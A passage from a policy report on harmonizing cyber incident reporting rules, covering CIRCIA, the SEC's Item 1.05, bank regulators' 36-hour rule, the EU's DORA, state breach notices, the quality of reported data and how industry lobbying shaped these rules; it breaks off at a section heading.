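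The agreements are meant to ensure that CISA still receives the report. If a bank told its own regulator about a new kind of attack and the regulator did not pass the report on, CISA could not warn other banks.

Credit unions show why matching deadlines is not enough. They must already report to the National Credit Union Administration within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a reportable incident has occurred, which is also CIRCIA's deadline. But the trade association NAFCU warned in its *Regulatory Comment CISA Cyber Incident Reporting* that CISA wanted more forensic detail and more follow-up reports than the credit union regulator does. This could make the exception hard for credit unions to use.

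Banks would have more trouble qualifying for the exception, because their 36-hour notice can be a phone call with no technical detail. For them to qualify, bank regulators would have to require more detailed reports, or CISA would have to accept less detail.

According to the Congressional Research Service, lawmakers and companies complained that CISA had set a standard so strict that few existing rules, if any, would meet it. Rep. Andrew Garbarino urged CISA to be more flexible. Congress could write a lower standard into the statute, but CISA would still have to negotiate with one agency after another, which could take years.

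Even a generous exception would excuse companies only from reporting to CISA. They would still owe their other federal reports, as CISA says in the proposed rule. A company that used the exception would also have to preserve the same records, according to a CISA overview (2024). For the bank in the example, the exception could remove at most the two reports to CISA, which are not compulsory yet. The bank would still have to notify investors, customers, New York and the European authorities.

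Electric companies already have a more modest arrangement. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), they can use an Energy Department form to submit the incident reports that grid reliability standards require. The department's rules and the reliability standards still have different thresholds, so a company has to check both, but it can fill in one form.

### Consultations, panels and bills

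The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, asked for comments on harmonization in 2023. It received 86 responses from 11 of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Respondents overwhelmingly agreed that the lack of harmonization and reciprocity was a problem for security and competitiveness. Harry Coker, a former director of the office, said the trend was toward "more fragmentation, not more harmonization".

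GAO then convened industry panels in May 2025, September 2025 and July 2026. In the May panels, some participants said that their staff spent up to half their time on cybersecurity compliance. That figure covers every kind of cybersecurity rule, not just incident reporting. Fewer than 40 percent of the 125 reporting requirements that GAO later counted are for incident reports, and companies also spend time on security measures that they don't have to report.

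The September panel, which GAO summarized in March 2026, raised more specific complaints. One participant's sector already had to report incidents to its regulator within one hour and expected CIRCIA to require a second report within 72 hours. A few participants wanted a single reporting mechanism in each sector, run by one regulator. One participant favored putting one body in charge of consistency across the government, but several others feared a one-size-fits-all approach from officials who did not know their industries.

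In July 2026, participants from finance described a situation much like the bank's in the example. According to Ampyx Cyber, they listed a report to the credit union regulator within 72 hours, a report to CISA within 24 to 72 hours and an SEC notice within four business days, each with its own definition of an incident.

These panels are good evidence of what companies find difficult, but poor evidence of how common those difficulties are. Seven people sat on the September panel and six on the July one. GAO chose them from organizations that had commented on CIRCIA or answered the National Cyber Director, so they were already interested in changing the rules. The September panel included Google, the cable association NCTA and America's Credit Unions. Nobody represented the customers or investors who receive some of the reports.

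The Streamlining Federal Cybersecurity Regulations Act, which senators introduced in 2024 and again in May 2025, would create a committee under the National Cyber Director to write common requirements and test them with three to five agencies. But participation in the test would be voluntary, and the committee's advice on new rules would not be binding. The bill also does not directly address conflicts between existing rules, so it would do little for a bank facing the deadlines in the table.

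Meanwhile, the executive branch's work on harmonization has slowed. GAO found that a forum of federal regulators had been inactive since late 2024, and that a White House review had paused work under an earlier critical infrastructure policy. In March 2026, the White House promised in a national cyber strategy to streamline regulation, but by July it had not released implementation plans. The National Cyber Director's office did not answer GAO's questions.

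### Europe's single report and a common format

The European Union has harmonized incident reporting in finance more than the United States has. Under DORA, a financial company generally reports a major incident to one authority, which passes the information to the others that need it. The same report satisfies duties the company would otherwise have under the EU's general cybersecurity directive. DORA also uses common templates and numerical thresholds. For example, one test for a major incident is whether it costs the company more than €100,000.

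DORA's three-stage reporting offers a way to avoid the conflict between American bank regulators and CISA. Under DORA, a firm sends its supervisor a short notice within hours and the technical detail later, through the same channel. American agencies could similarly let a bank open a file with its 36-hour notice and complete it by CISA's deadline. The bank's regulator and CISA would both get what they need, although the bank would still do much of the same work.

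DORA does not replace the GDPR, so the Irish subsidiary in the example still has to report the stolen records to a data protection authority. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a portal, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, where a company could submit information once to meet its duties under DORA, the GDPR and several other laws. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the legislation, and ENISA would then have about 18 months to build the portal.

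For banks that operate on several continents, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, published a common format in April 2025. The Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) sets out standard fields for describing an incident, its impact and how the company resolved it. National authorities can adopt all, part or none of it. If every regulator in the example adopted FIRE, the bank's staff would spend less time rewriting the same facts. The bank would still have the same deadlines and the same number of recipients, because FIRE does not set thresholds or deadlines.

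### Reporting once and reporting less

Robert Silvers, who chaired the council behind the 2023 inventory, said that "everybody is desperate for some harmonization", according to Insurance Journal's *US Federal Agencies Aim to Streamline ‘Hodgepodge’ of Cyber Reporting Rules* (2023). People agree on harmonization partly because they use the word for two different requests. One is to let a company report once and have agencies share the report, in which case the government learns as much as before. The other is to let a company report less, through a higher threshold or a shorter form, in which case the government may lose information that nobody else collects.

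In its complaint about the exception, NAFCU mainly wanted credit unions to be able to report once, to their own regulator, without contacting CISA separately. GAO's September panel similarly asked for one reporting mechanism in each sector. Under either proposal, agencies could still learn about all the incidents they hear about now.

The financial associations campaigning to repeal Item 1.05 are asking to report less. Their fallback is to harmonize around the bank regulators' definition, which is the narrower of the two. Agencies could also harmonize by adopting the broader definition, but the associations do not suggest this.

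Others combine the two requests, as Todd Klessman of SIFMA did in the interview with Weldon. Wiley's *GAO Confirms Cyber Reporting Burdens as CIRCIA Rules Loom* says that many comments on CIRCIA objected to the lack of harmonization as well as the rule's scope and burden. Asking for both is not dishonest, but evidence for one does not support the other. For example, the 13 federal forms are a good reason to create a common form, but they don't justify raising the threshold.

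Governments also mix the requests. The March 2026 White House strategy called for aligning CIRCIA "with industry preferences to reduce regulatory burden", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. In Europe, the Commission's proposal for a single entry point would also extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and require reports to data protection authorities only for breaches that pose a high risk to people. The single entry point would save work without losing information, but under the higher threshold authorities would no longer receive reports of some breaches.

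### Why regulators keep separate rules

Regulators' main defense is that their reports serve different purposes. CISA divides the rules into two groups. Rules about national security, the economy or public safety usually have short deadlines and require reports to a federal agency. Rules about privacy and consumers tend to allow more time and often require notice to the people affected. Financial regulators want early warning so they can act before a problem spreads through the system. The Coast Guard says its reports and CISA's serve "complementary but distinct operational purposes".

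The Congressional Research Service points out that a single definition could also fit some industries badly. An attack on a ship's navigation system has little in common with one on a stock exchange, and a definition that Congress fixed in law might not keep up with new threats. Sending every report to one agency would also be risky if that agency was short of staff, as CISA was in 2025 and 2026. Industry worries that hackers would target a central collection of reports, but the Congressional Research Service replies that agencies have long held sensitive company information.

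Healey accepts the argument from purpose, but he argues that attempts at harmonization will keep failing until government officials can say what decisions a report is supposed to inform. In his view, those decisions should determine the deadline and the questions.

This test is sensible, but the existing rules only partly meet it. Different purposes can justify several recipients and deadlines, but they don't explain why 19 of 22 agencies would not accept another agency's form, or why companies had to use ten websites. Agencies could fix those problems without changing what any of them learns.

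## Did harmonization improve the reported data?

Nobody has shown that harmonization improved the reported data, and no published study appears to isolate its effect on the quality of incident reports. Such a study would be hard to design. American agencies have harmonized too little to test the idea. The European Union has gone further, but in finance it introduced new definitions, deadlines and forms all at once, so their separate effects are hard to measure.

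The evidence is less direct. Lawyers have compared companies' filings from before and after SEC staff clarified one threshold in 2024. State breach records show what happens to data without a common form. European supervisors have published results from the first year of reporting under DORA.

### Five measures of quality

A change that improves data in one respect can make it worse in another, so it helps to separate five measures:

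- Coverage is the share of serious incidents that companies report.
- Accuracy is whether the reported facts are true.
- Timeliness is whether a report arrives soon enough for the recipient to use it.
- Completeness is whether a report contains the facts the recipient needs, such as how the attackers got in.
- Comparability is whether two organizations that suffer the same kind of attack describe it in the same way.

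Coverage is the hardest to measure, because an agency has no record of incidents it never heard about. Researchers need a second list to compare with the official one. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals, Clinics, and Other Health Care* compared attacks from 2016 to 2021, gathered from other sources, with HHS's public breach portal, and recorded which attacks never appeared there and how many days the others took to appear. Few reporting rules have had a check like this, so most claims about better data concern only the reports that agencies received.

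### Why cleaner data can be worse data

Suppose an industry has 1,000 incidents in a year, 50 of them serious. Under a broad trigger, companies must report incidents that could cause harm, while under a narrow one they must report only those that have already disrupted the business.

| | Broad trigger | Narrow trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 425 | 49 |
| Serious incidents reported | 45 | 30 |
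| Serious incidents missed | 5 | 20 |
| Serious share of all reports | 11% | 61% |

With the narrow trigger, the agency misses 20 serious incidents instead of five. The missing cases might include stolen designs or an intruder waiting inside a power company's network, because neither disrupts anything at first. An official who saw only the reports wouldn't know about these cases, and would probably think the trigger had improved the reports because there are far fewer of them and most of them matter.

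The narrow trigger would still be better for an agency that could not sort its reports. If its staff had time to study only 50 and picked them at random from the 425, they would study about five serious incidents. Under the narrow trigger, they could study every report, which would cover 30 serious incidents.

A common form lets staff sort reports without changing the trigger. If every company answers the same questions about the damage and the method of attack, staff can read the worst cases first and group related attacks. Suppose 12 of the 45 serious reports describe break-ins with stolen passwords. In their own words, victims might write "credential theft", "unauthorized login" or "VPN compromise", and a search for one phrase might find only four. If the form has a standard list of techniques and the companies use it correctly, a search finds all 12. With the same form and the narrow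 trigger, staff would probably find about eight, because a third of the 45 reports would never have arrived.

The form does nothing about the five serious incidents that companies fail to report even under the broad trigger. It speeds up reporting only if it is also quicker to fill in.

### How the SEC's 2024 guidance changed filings

Erik Gerding's statement of May 21, 2024, which reserved Item 1.05 for material incidents, is the closest thing to a test of a tighter threshold. A company that first disclosed an incident voluntarily under Item 8.01 and later decided it was material would then have four business days to file under Item 1.05. If an attack was clearly material but its effects were still unknown, the company should file first and add the effects in an amendment. Gerding also reminded companies that materiality doesn't depend only on finances.

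The figures below come from *Lessons Learned* (2025), in which the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton counted the filings made before and after the statement, through the end of 2024.

| | Before the statement | After the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Companies filing under Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Of these, companies whose first filing named a material impact | 2 | 5 |
| Companies filing under Item 8.01 | 6 | 28 |

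The statement seems to have moved filings from one heading to the other without reducing the total. The two headings together had 23 companies in the five months before the statement and 37 in the seven months after. Three companies used both headings in the later period, so the second total may be 34. Either way, the monthly rate changed little.

Filings under Item 1.05 also became more relevant, as reports did under the narrow trigger in the example. The share that named a material impact at the outset rose from 12 to 56 percent. Unlike in the example, investors could still read about many of the other incidents under Item 8.01. Filing under that item is voluntary, so nobody knows how many incidents companies did not disclose.

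The numbers are small, and the statement may not be the only cause. SEC staff also sent 14 letters about individual filings between late May and late July. One went to AT&T, which had disclosed that hackers stole call and text-message records for nearly all its customers, but had not decided whether the theft was likely to have a material effect on its finances. The staff asked why AT&T had used Item 1.05, what types of data the hackers took, how many customers were affected, how long the hackers had access and what methods they used. AT&T argued that an incident could be material without having any material impact to disclose, and the staff disagreed. Companies therefore have a clearer test than the rule's text gave them, at least while the staff hold that view.

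### How good are the filings?

Item 1.05 filings have been fairly prompt. In Debevoise's sample of 26 companies, the median company filed 4.5 business days after detecting the incident, and nearly half filed within four, although the deadline runs only from the date a company decides the incident is material. The mean was 7.88 days because a few companies took much longer. These figures probably overstate how quickly companies report, because the sample leaves out companies that were still deciding or had wrongly decided not to file.

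The filings are less complete. Of the 26 companies Debevoise counted, seven named a material impact in their first filing and two more did so in an amendment, or 35 percent in all. IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025) reports that fewer than 10 percent of disclosed incidents came with a description of material impact. The figures may differ because Debevoise included only companies that used Item 1.05. Many early filings were about incidents that had no material impact to describe, so the low percentages only partly reflect missing information.

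Companies were more forthcoming about what had happened. In Debevoise's sample of 26, 65 percent reported disrupted operations, and 20 said attackers had accessed or taken data. Six of those 20 described the data or the attackers' target in the first filing, and nine did so only in an amendment. None of the 26 disclosed paying a ransom.

Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) concluded that companies reported quickly but gave little more than the minimum detail. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, covers 41 companies that filed from April 2024. It found that the more recent filings had more detail about affected systems and stolen data than those from the rule's first months, especially under Item 1.05. Both findings could be right, since the first filings contained so little.

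Half of the companies in Debevoise's sample amended their reports. Companies are supposed to file an amendment within four business days of learning a missing fact. In their Greenberg Traurig study, Valdetero and van Wengen could not check whether companies met this deadline, because the filings don't say when the company learned the new facts. Adding that one date to the filings would make the deadline checkable.

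Even the number of filings is uncertain. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) counts 54 reports from 36 companies under Item 1.05 by November 12, 2025. ComplianceHub.Wiki, which summarizes a later Debevoise tracker, gives 29 companies under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01. The two counts may differ in how they treat companies that used both headings. Researchers who can't agree on a total for a few dozen public documents on one form will have more trouble counting thousands of notices on many forms.

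### Breach notices that leave out the cause

State breach notices have become much less informative. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a nonprofit that helps victims of identity crime, checks whether each notice explains how the attack happened. In 2020 nearly all of them did. The center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) shows that 45 percent lacked this information in 2023, 65 percent in 2024 and 70 percent in 2025. Its *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) puts the share at 76 percent for the first half of 2026, the highest on record. The center had to file 972 of that half-year's 1,803 incidents under "Cyberattacks: Not Specified" (Digital Transactions, 2026).

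The nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found a smaller gap in the same six months. Its *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) lists the cause as unknown for 33.8 percent of breaches, up from 22.6 percent in 2022. The two groups probably have different standards for a known cause, but the notices are getting worse by either one. If a company writes only that hackers entered its network, the Clearinghouse can classify the breach as hacking, but the Identity Theft Resource Center still doesn't know how the hackers got in, which is what someone trying to prevent the next attack needs to know.

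State agencies are partly responsible for the growing share of breaches with no identifiable cause. More of them now publish a summary table without the letter that the company sent to its customers, and the cause usually appears only in the letter. The Clearinghouse found letters for 70 percent of breaches in 2022 but only 62 percent in early 2026. Companies are also responsible, because the share with no identifiable cause has more than doubled even among breaches with a public letter.

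Harmonization can't have caused this decline, since the states still have separate laws. But separate laws don't explain it well either, because companies had to follow almost as many in 2020, when nearly every notice gave a cause. The center's president, James Lee, urged businesses to "prioritize transparency over liability mitigation", which suggests that fear of lawsuits is part of the reason. If so, a common definition of a breach would not help much. Requiring companies to state the cause would address the problem more directly, although they might give vague answers.

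Separate state laws make the records hard to compare. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) compares what state attorneys general published as of June 2023. California required companies to report breaches affecting more than 500 residents, Hawaii's threshold was 1,000, and Maine had no minimum. Maine and Indiana published both the number of residents affected and the national total, while California published neither. Researchers could therefore compare the size of breaches in Maine and Indiana but not in California, the most populous state.

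The Clearinghouse also found that 36 states require companies to report breaches to a state agency, but only 21 of them publish the reports. Because one breach can produce reports in many states, Clearinghouse staff had to sort 5,429 reports from early 2026 into 1,969 separate breaches.

In the largest of those breaches, attackers broke into Canvas in April 2026. Instructure, which owns the learning platform, says more than 8,000 institutions use it. The breach led to just fifteen public filings in four states, and only Massachusetts among them requires a count of affected residents. The filings with a confirmed number total about 18,400 people, while a Wisconsin listing repeats the attackers' unverified claim of 275 million. A common state form that required a national total would have narrowed that range, if Instructure knew it.

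Federal health records show that reports can use the same form and still leave out important information. Since 2009, health organizations across the country have reported large breaches to HHS under one rule. But HHS classifies ransomware attacks, which can shut a hospital, as "hacking or IT incidents", together with every other intrusion. *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* therefore had to identify the ransomware attacks among 6,468 breaches from clues in the written descriptions, such as a ransom demand or the name of a known gang. For breaches that HHS was still investigating, the study used web searches.

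### The first results from DORA

European finance is the best place to see harmonized reporting in practice, as companies there began sending common three-stage reports in January 2025. The European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, securities and insurance, published the first results in June 2026. Their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* covers 3,383 major incidents.

The common format has already let supervisors see patterns across the industry. About a third of the incidents affected more than one country, and 29 percent began with a failure at another firm, such as a technology supplier. Reports jumped in February 2025, when a storage fault stopped the euro area's main payment system for about ten hours, and again in April, when Spain and Portugal lost power. If banks, insurers and exchanges had used different forms, supervisors would have had to combine the reports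 by hand to see these patterns.

The quality of the individual reports was mixed. About 15 percent of notified incidents had no final report by the cutoff of February 5, 2026, and the authorities left them out of the analysis, though some may still have been open rather than overdue. About 93 percent of submissions passed the checks for inclusion, but these checks were basic because a full automated set did not yet exist.

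The financial data were especially poor. Almost 40 percent of the incidents were reported as costing nothing, and another 15 percent had no cost entered. The authorities suspect mistakes, because staff time counts as a cost and it is hard to imagine a major incident that takes none. About a third of the entries for money recovered, for example from insurance, were unusable, and some companies had entered a date instead of an amount.

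Companies also applied the common definitions differently. One data-reporting firm used the criteria for a major incident in its own way for much of the year, which inflated the total for its sector. The authorities think some banks failed to tick every category that applied, so payment problems may look rarer than they were. And because each affected company reports separately, one failed supplier can produce dozens of reports, so the total of 3,383 counts some events more than once.

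These are plausible problems for a first year, and they may shrink as the authorities introduce automated checks in 2026. But the results don't show whether harmonization improved anything, because they have no baseline. Banks and payment companies had reported major incidents under an older EU law since 2018, so a comparison might have been possible for them, but the authorities did not publish one. Banks accounted for more than 60 percent of the reported incidents, perhaps partly because they were already used to reporting under the older law.

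The authorities conclude that a harmonized framework is "a key element" in making supervisors aware of technology risks in time. Their findings about cross-border incidents partly support this, but the authorities helped design the framework and did not publish how many companies met the four-hour deadline for the first notice. They have weaker evidence for their suggestion that security is working well because only 10 percent of the major incidents were cyberattacks. That figure could be low because companies stopped most attacks or because they failed to recognize or report some of the serious ones.

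### What CISA's new form fixes

CISA's voluntary form of November 2026 is a more modest attempt to improve data. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the agency removed duplicate questions and made others more specific. The form takes its standard vocabulary from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attack techniques. As in the stolen-password example, shared terms should help analysts notice when reports from different victims describe the same campaign. According to Mascellino, the changes drew on years of feedback, and CISA said better data would help it make such connections.

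The form mainly makes reports easier to compare, and its narrower questions should make them more complete. It may also save some time. CISA estimates that a report takes 30 minutes, including gathering the information. People who sign in can save a draft, but the previous version of the portal also allowed this. Organizations can still report by email, and those reports may not use the standard terms.

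Even a well-designed form can't ensure wide coverage, because most organizations don't have to report to CISA and can ignore the form if they would rather keep quiet. The form has also been in use for only a month, and CISA has not published any results.

In the example with 1,000 incidents, the broad trigger produces 376 more reports than the narrow one. At the estimated 30 minutes each, they would take companies roughly 188 hours. The agency would learn of 15 additional serious incidents, or one for about every twelve and a half hours of work. That seems well worth the time if even one report lets another company stop an attack. The reports would actually take longer, because a compulsory report usually needs a lawyer's attention and might have more questions than CISA's voluntary form.

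### Would fewer questions and later deadlines help?

Industry groups argue that shorter forms and later deadlines would make reports more accurate. At the town halls on CIRCIA, a health insurers' association said asking for less information would improve accuracy and speed, according to CyberScoop. SIFMA and the other financial associations say Item 1.05 forces companies to publish incomplete and possibly misleading accounts of attacks that are still developing. Without it, they argue, investors would get "fewer but more meaningful reports".

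Early reports do contain mistakes. One company in Debevoise's sample blamed a foreign government for the attack it suffered, then corrected its report to blame a criminal gang. An error like that could mislead investors and might send other potential victims looking for the wrong intruder. The unusable answers in Europe also suggest that companies answer some questions carelessly when they see no point in them, so agencies should stop asking questions whose answers they never use.

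Thirteen companies amended their filings, but according to Debevoise, the amendments mostly added information, such as details of the impact, progress on repairs and further actions by the attackers. An incomplete first report followed by a fuller one is more useful to investors than a single late report, if the company says clearly what it doesn't yet know.

More time doesn't guarantee accuracy either. European companies give their costs in the final report, which is due up to a month after the second one, and those were some of the worst answers. The American bank Flagstar announced a cyberattack in January 2021, almost three years before Item 1.05 introduced the four-day deadline. It said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customer information. The SEC alleged that Flagstar had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customers' Social Security numbers and account details.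 Flagstar paid $3.5 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also found that the bank's procedures lacked guidance on how to assess materiality and who was responsible for doing so, which a longer deadline would not have fixed.

The case for shorter forms depends on which questions are removed. Analysts lose nothing if duplicates are removed. Removing questions about the method of attack would make reports quicker to write and might reduce the number of false statements, but CISA could no longer tell other companies what to look for. Analysts also need some of the information about security measures that many town-hall speakers wanted to drop, because a warning is much more useful if it includes which defense failed. Healey's test, that the government should know what decision each answer will inform, would keep both kinds of question and might remove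 many others.

Staged reporting, as under DORA, eases the conflict between speed and accuracy because a company can explain the cause later, when it is more likely to know it. But a company has little reason to finish the paperwork once it has dealt with the emergency, and some final reports in Europe are missing. Supervisors there plan to spend part of 2026 identifying overdue reports and following up with the companies responsible.

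## Which industry arguments changed the rules?

Industry has changed disclosure rules most by arguing that early disclosure helps attackers and that broad triggers produce too many trivial reports. It has won smaller concessions by complaining about cost and duplication. Fear of liability seems to have influenced Congress but had very little effect on the SEC. Arguments about conflicting state laws and lack of legal authority have not yet produced a lasting change.

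These are all inferences, because officials seldom say that a lobbyist persuaded them. When they do credit outsiders, they may have reasons other than having been persuaded.

### How to tell whether lobbying worked

The usual method is to compare a proposed rule with the final one, list the changes, and check which of them commenters had requested. The agency's published explanation may give its reason for each change. The hardest step is to look for other causes of those changes.

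The 36-hour rule for banks is among the clearest cases of industry arguments changing a rule. Most commenters called the proposed definitions too broad, and the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC said they narrowed them to address comments and reduce unnecessary notices. But the regulators also said their draft covered more than they had intended, so they might have narrowed it even if no bank had commented.

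Other matches between industry requests and rule changes are weaker evidence of industry influence. A member of Congress, another agency or the rule's own drafters may have wanted the same change as a trade association. Drafters may also include a provision so that they can give it up later, in which case a coalition that gets it removed has won very little. One of the lawyers behind California's breach law thought its notification clause might be used this way.

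An agency's own account isn't conclusive either. Agencies have to consider public comments, and a court may overturn a rule if the agency ignored important ones, so they have good reason to say they were responsive. According to Inside Cybersecurity, SEC chair Gary Gensler said the commission had streamlined its disclosure rule "in response to public comment". The text supports his claim, but he was also defending the rule.

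Comparing texts also misses anything that happened before the agency published a proposal. Lobbyists talk to officials during drafting, and if they persuade an agency to drop an idea then, researchers have no proposal or comment letters to study. The SEC relied on guidance from 2011 until it proposed Item 1.05 in 2022, and the comment file can't show whether anyone had talked the agency out of acting sooner.

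Some pressure goes through Congress instead. Hall and Miler argue that lobbyists "subsidize" legislators who intervene in an agency's decisions, which are otherwise hard for a legislator to contest. An agency might change a rule after a call from a congressional office, and a researcher who looked only at comment letters would miss the lobbyist's role.

Agencies also try to protect themselves. The political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter found that agencies under pressure from interest groups strategically propose complicated rules and allow less time for rulemaking, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019). A rule may therefore survive unchanged because the objections were weak or because the agency made it hard to object effectively.

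### What research on rulemaking has found

Political scientists have used these methods on hundreds of federal rules, though none of the studies below is specifically about incident disclosure. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analyzed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that businesses influenced the final rules while other commenters did not, and that businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of commenters. Earlier studies reached different conclusions.

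The two financial rules fit this pattern loosely. Banks and their associations dominated the small set of comments on the 36-hour rule and got the definitions they wanted. Large investors also commented on the SEC's rule, and there companies won shorter reports but not a later deadline.

In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied lobbying at a later stage, when the White House budget office reviews a final rule before publication. They identified 1,526 final rules that the office reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Interest groups lobbied the office on only 126 of them, and 119 of those had usable data. For those 119, they used plagiarism-detection software to compare the draft the agency submitted with the rule it published. Agencies had already responded to public comments before submitting their drafts, so those responses could not account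 for the differences.

Half of the rules changed by 11 percent or less, but one changed by 86 percent. Each additional group that lobbied was associated with about 0.6 percentage points more change, and each additional meeting attended only by industry groups with 2.3 points more. Haeder and Yackee caution that these associations may not be causal, since officials may meet more groups about rules they were going to rewrite anyway. The two researchers tried to account for this by controlling for a rule's complexity, its economic importance and earlier White House interest in it.

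The study found no statistically significant effect for meetings attended only by public interest groups. The estimated effect, about 5 points per meeting, was larger than industry's but too imprecise to rule out zero, so the result does not show that officials ignored those groups. The study therefore provides good evidence that industry lobbying is associated with changes to rules, but much weaker evidence that officials treat industry better than its opponents.

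Haeder and Yackee also didn't measure whether the changes made rules stricter or looser. Their count of altered words therefore can't establish that White House review is fundamentally deregulatory, though it may be. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* interprets the study as further evidence that it is. Judge-Lord uses a more suitable measure in *Policy Influence*. He uses software to help identify coalitions, then reads a random sample of rules and records whether each coalition got the outcome it sought. This shows the direction of a change, though a coalition might have got the same outcome without lobbying.

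Two older studies that Haeder and Yackee discuss found less influence. Croley found that most rules changed when groups lobbied the White House about them, but did not conclude that lobbying caused the changes. The other study found little evidence that such lobbying generally changes rules. Both relied on the budget office's record of whether a rule had changed, which does not distinguish a corrected comma from a deleted requirement.

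Independent commissions such as the SEC and FCC were exempt from White House review in those years, so this research does not apply directly to their disclosure rules. It is more relevant to CISA's rule under CIRCIA, which has been under review since October. If researchers can obtain the draft CISA submitted, they will be able to make the same comparison.

Studies suggest that a coalition's influence depends on who joins as well as how many do. Nelson and Yackee (2012) found that coalitions had more influence when they were larger and their members agreed. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined jointly signed comments on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favored recommendations from coalitions that combined different kinds of organizations, but not from those dominated by business. Dwidar's dissertation,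 *Power to the partner*, also found that groups representing minorities gained little from lobbying together unless they had more elite partners.

Policy historians give business even less credit. They often attribute major policy changes to advocacy groups rather than to the far more numerous business groups, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014). Business could still have a lot of influence on disclosure rules, because a historian would record that California passed a breach law but would probably not notice that legislators replaced "accessed" with "acquired" before passing it.

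### Seven arguments compared

In the table, the evidence of influence is strong if an agency made a change that commenters had requested and gave their argument as a reason. It is moderate if the wording and timing fit but nobody gave a reason, and weak if little connects the argument to the change.

| Argument | Where it succeeded | Where it failed | What it changed | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
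| Duplication | Bank rule, for major clearing and payment systems | SEC rule; most of CISA's proposal | Scope | Strong for the bank rule |
| Harm from early disclosure | SEC rule; perhaps CIRCIA | Attempts to delay SEC reports until containment; repeal of Item 1.05, so far | Content; date, in rare cases; perhaps recipient | Strong for the SEC; weak for CIRCIA |
| Too many trivial reports | Bank rule; some state breach laws; health rule, 2009–2013 | Health rule after 2013; states with acquisition triggers | Scope | Strong for the federal rules; moderate for the states |
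| Fear of liability | CIRCIA | SEC rule | Use of reports against the company | Moderate |
| Compliance cost | California's cheaper forms of notice; SEC rule on adding up small incidents | Exemption of smaller companies from the SEC rule | Scope; method of notice; start date for smaller companies | Strong for the SEC; moderate for California |
| Conflicting state laws | No clear case | National breach bills; SEC rule | Nothing | None |
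| Lack of legal authority | No lasting case | SEC rule; FCC rule, pending a new ruling | Nothing yet | None yet |

None of the seven did much to extend a reporting deadline. Congress chose 72 hours for CIRCIA instead of 24 after bank groups argued for more time, mainly on the grounds that companies know too little on the first day. The SEC likewise softened its wording on materiality decisions because commenters feared premature conclusions. Accuracy was therefore a better argument for more time than cost or duplication.

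The **duplication** argument worked when commenters could point to a specific rule that already required reporting. The bank regulators had planned to cover certain clearing and payment systems that the government considers important to financial stability. Two commenters objected that the SEC already required the systems it supervised to report incidents, and the regulators left out the whole group. They refused to exempt less important payment systems, some of which had no similar duty. They also rejected a claim that service providers' contracts with banks made a legal duty to notify unnecessary, because they wanted a consistent, enforceable duty.

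More general complaints about overlapping rules have achieved less. The SEC concluded that it "would not be practical" to harmonize Item 1.05 further, because other agencies' rules were not designed for investors. CISA can't reject the complaint as easily, because Congress told it to accept substantially similar reports. Its final rule will be a better test of the overlap argument than the SEC's was.

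The argument about **harm from early disclosure** did the most to shorten what companies must publish. The SEC said it dropped details because attackers might use them. It was also concerned by a commenter's claim that companies would share less information about threats if others might later use it to question their disclosure decisions. Industry won most of what it asked for on content, but the SEC never accepted that a company should keep an incident secret until it had contained the attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* notes that neither the shorter content nor the Attorney General's delay removes the risk of alerting attackers to weaknesses that a company hasn't fixed.

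Industry's complaint about **too many trivial reports** did more than any other argument to reduce the number of incidents companies have to report. It persuaded regulators because they also dislike reading useless reports, and because they could address it by changing a word or two. It may succeed again with CISA, although so far the agency has only asked, in February 2026, how it could refine its rule's scope and burden, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency to Hold Town Halls On Data Breach Reporting Changes* (2026).

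**Fear of liability** has a mixed record as an argument. The SEC lets companies "furnish" two kinds of public report, which reduces their legal exposure, because it doesn't want to discourage voluntary announcements. It saw no similar need to encourage reporting under Item 1.05, which is compulsory. But Congress protected compulsory reports as well in CIRCIA, perhaps because it wanted cooperation from companies it was not going to fine. Liability was not one of the three main requests in the bank groups' 2021 letter, so the letter doesn't show who secured those protections.

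Arguments about **compliance cost** rarely defeat a rule, but they can get an especially laborious part removed. The SEC agreed that companies might need extensive new controls to monitor every minor incident in case the incidents became material together. This was a better argument than citing a large total cost, because it identified a specific requirement that the SEC could remove while keeping the rest of the rule.

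**Conflicting state laws** gave companies a reason to want a national breach law, and committees approved bills that would have created one. But this reason did not determine which companies a national law should cover or how strict it should be. At the SEC, commenters argued that Item 1.05 might conflict with state insurance and privacy laws. One claimed that a federal statute left the matter to state insurance commissioners. The SEC replied that this commenter had identified no state insurance law that would conflict with the rule. It added that companies should tell investors promptly even if state law let them delay notifying customers.

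**Lack of legal authority** is a different kind of objection because an agency can't answer it by editing a few clauses. Peirce (2023), in *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers*, called the SEC's final rule "better than the proposal" but still thought it went beyond the commission's disclosure powers. The telecom associations are asking the full Sixth Circuit to strike down the FCC's breach rule on similar grounds. This argument has changed nothing so far, but if the associations win, it will have removed an entire federal rule.

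### Do agencies accept arguments that serve their own purpose?

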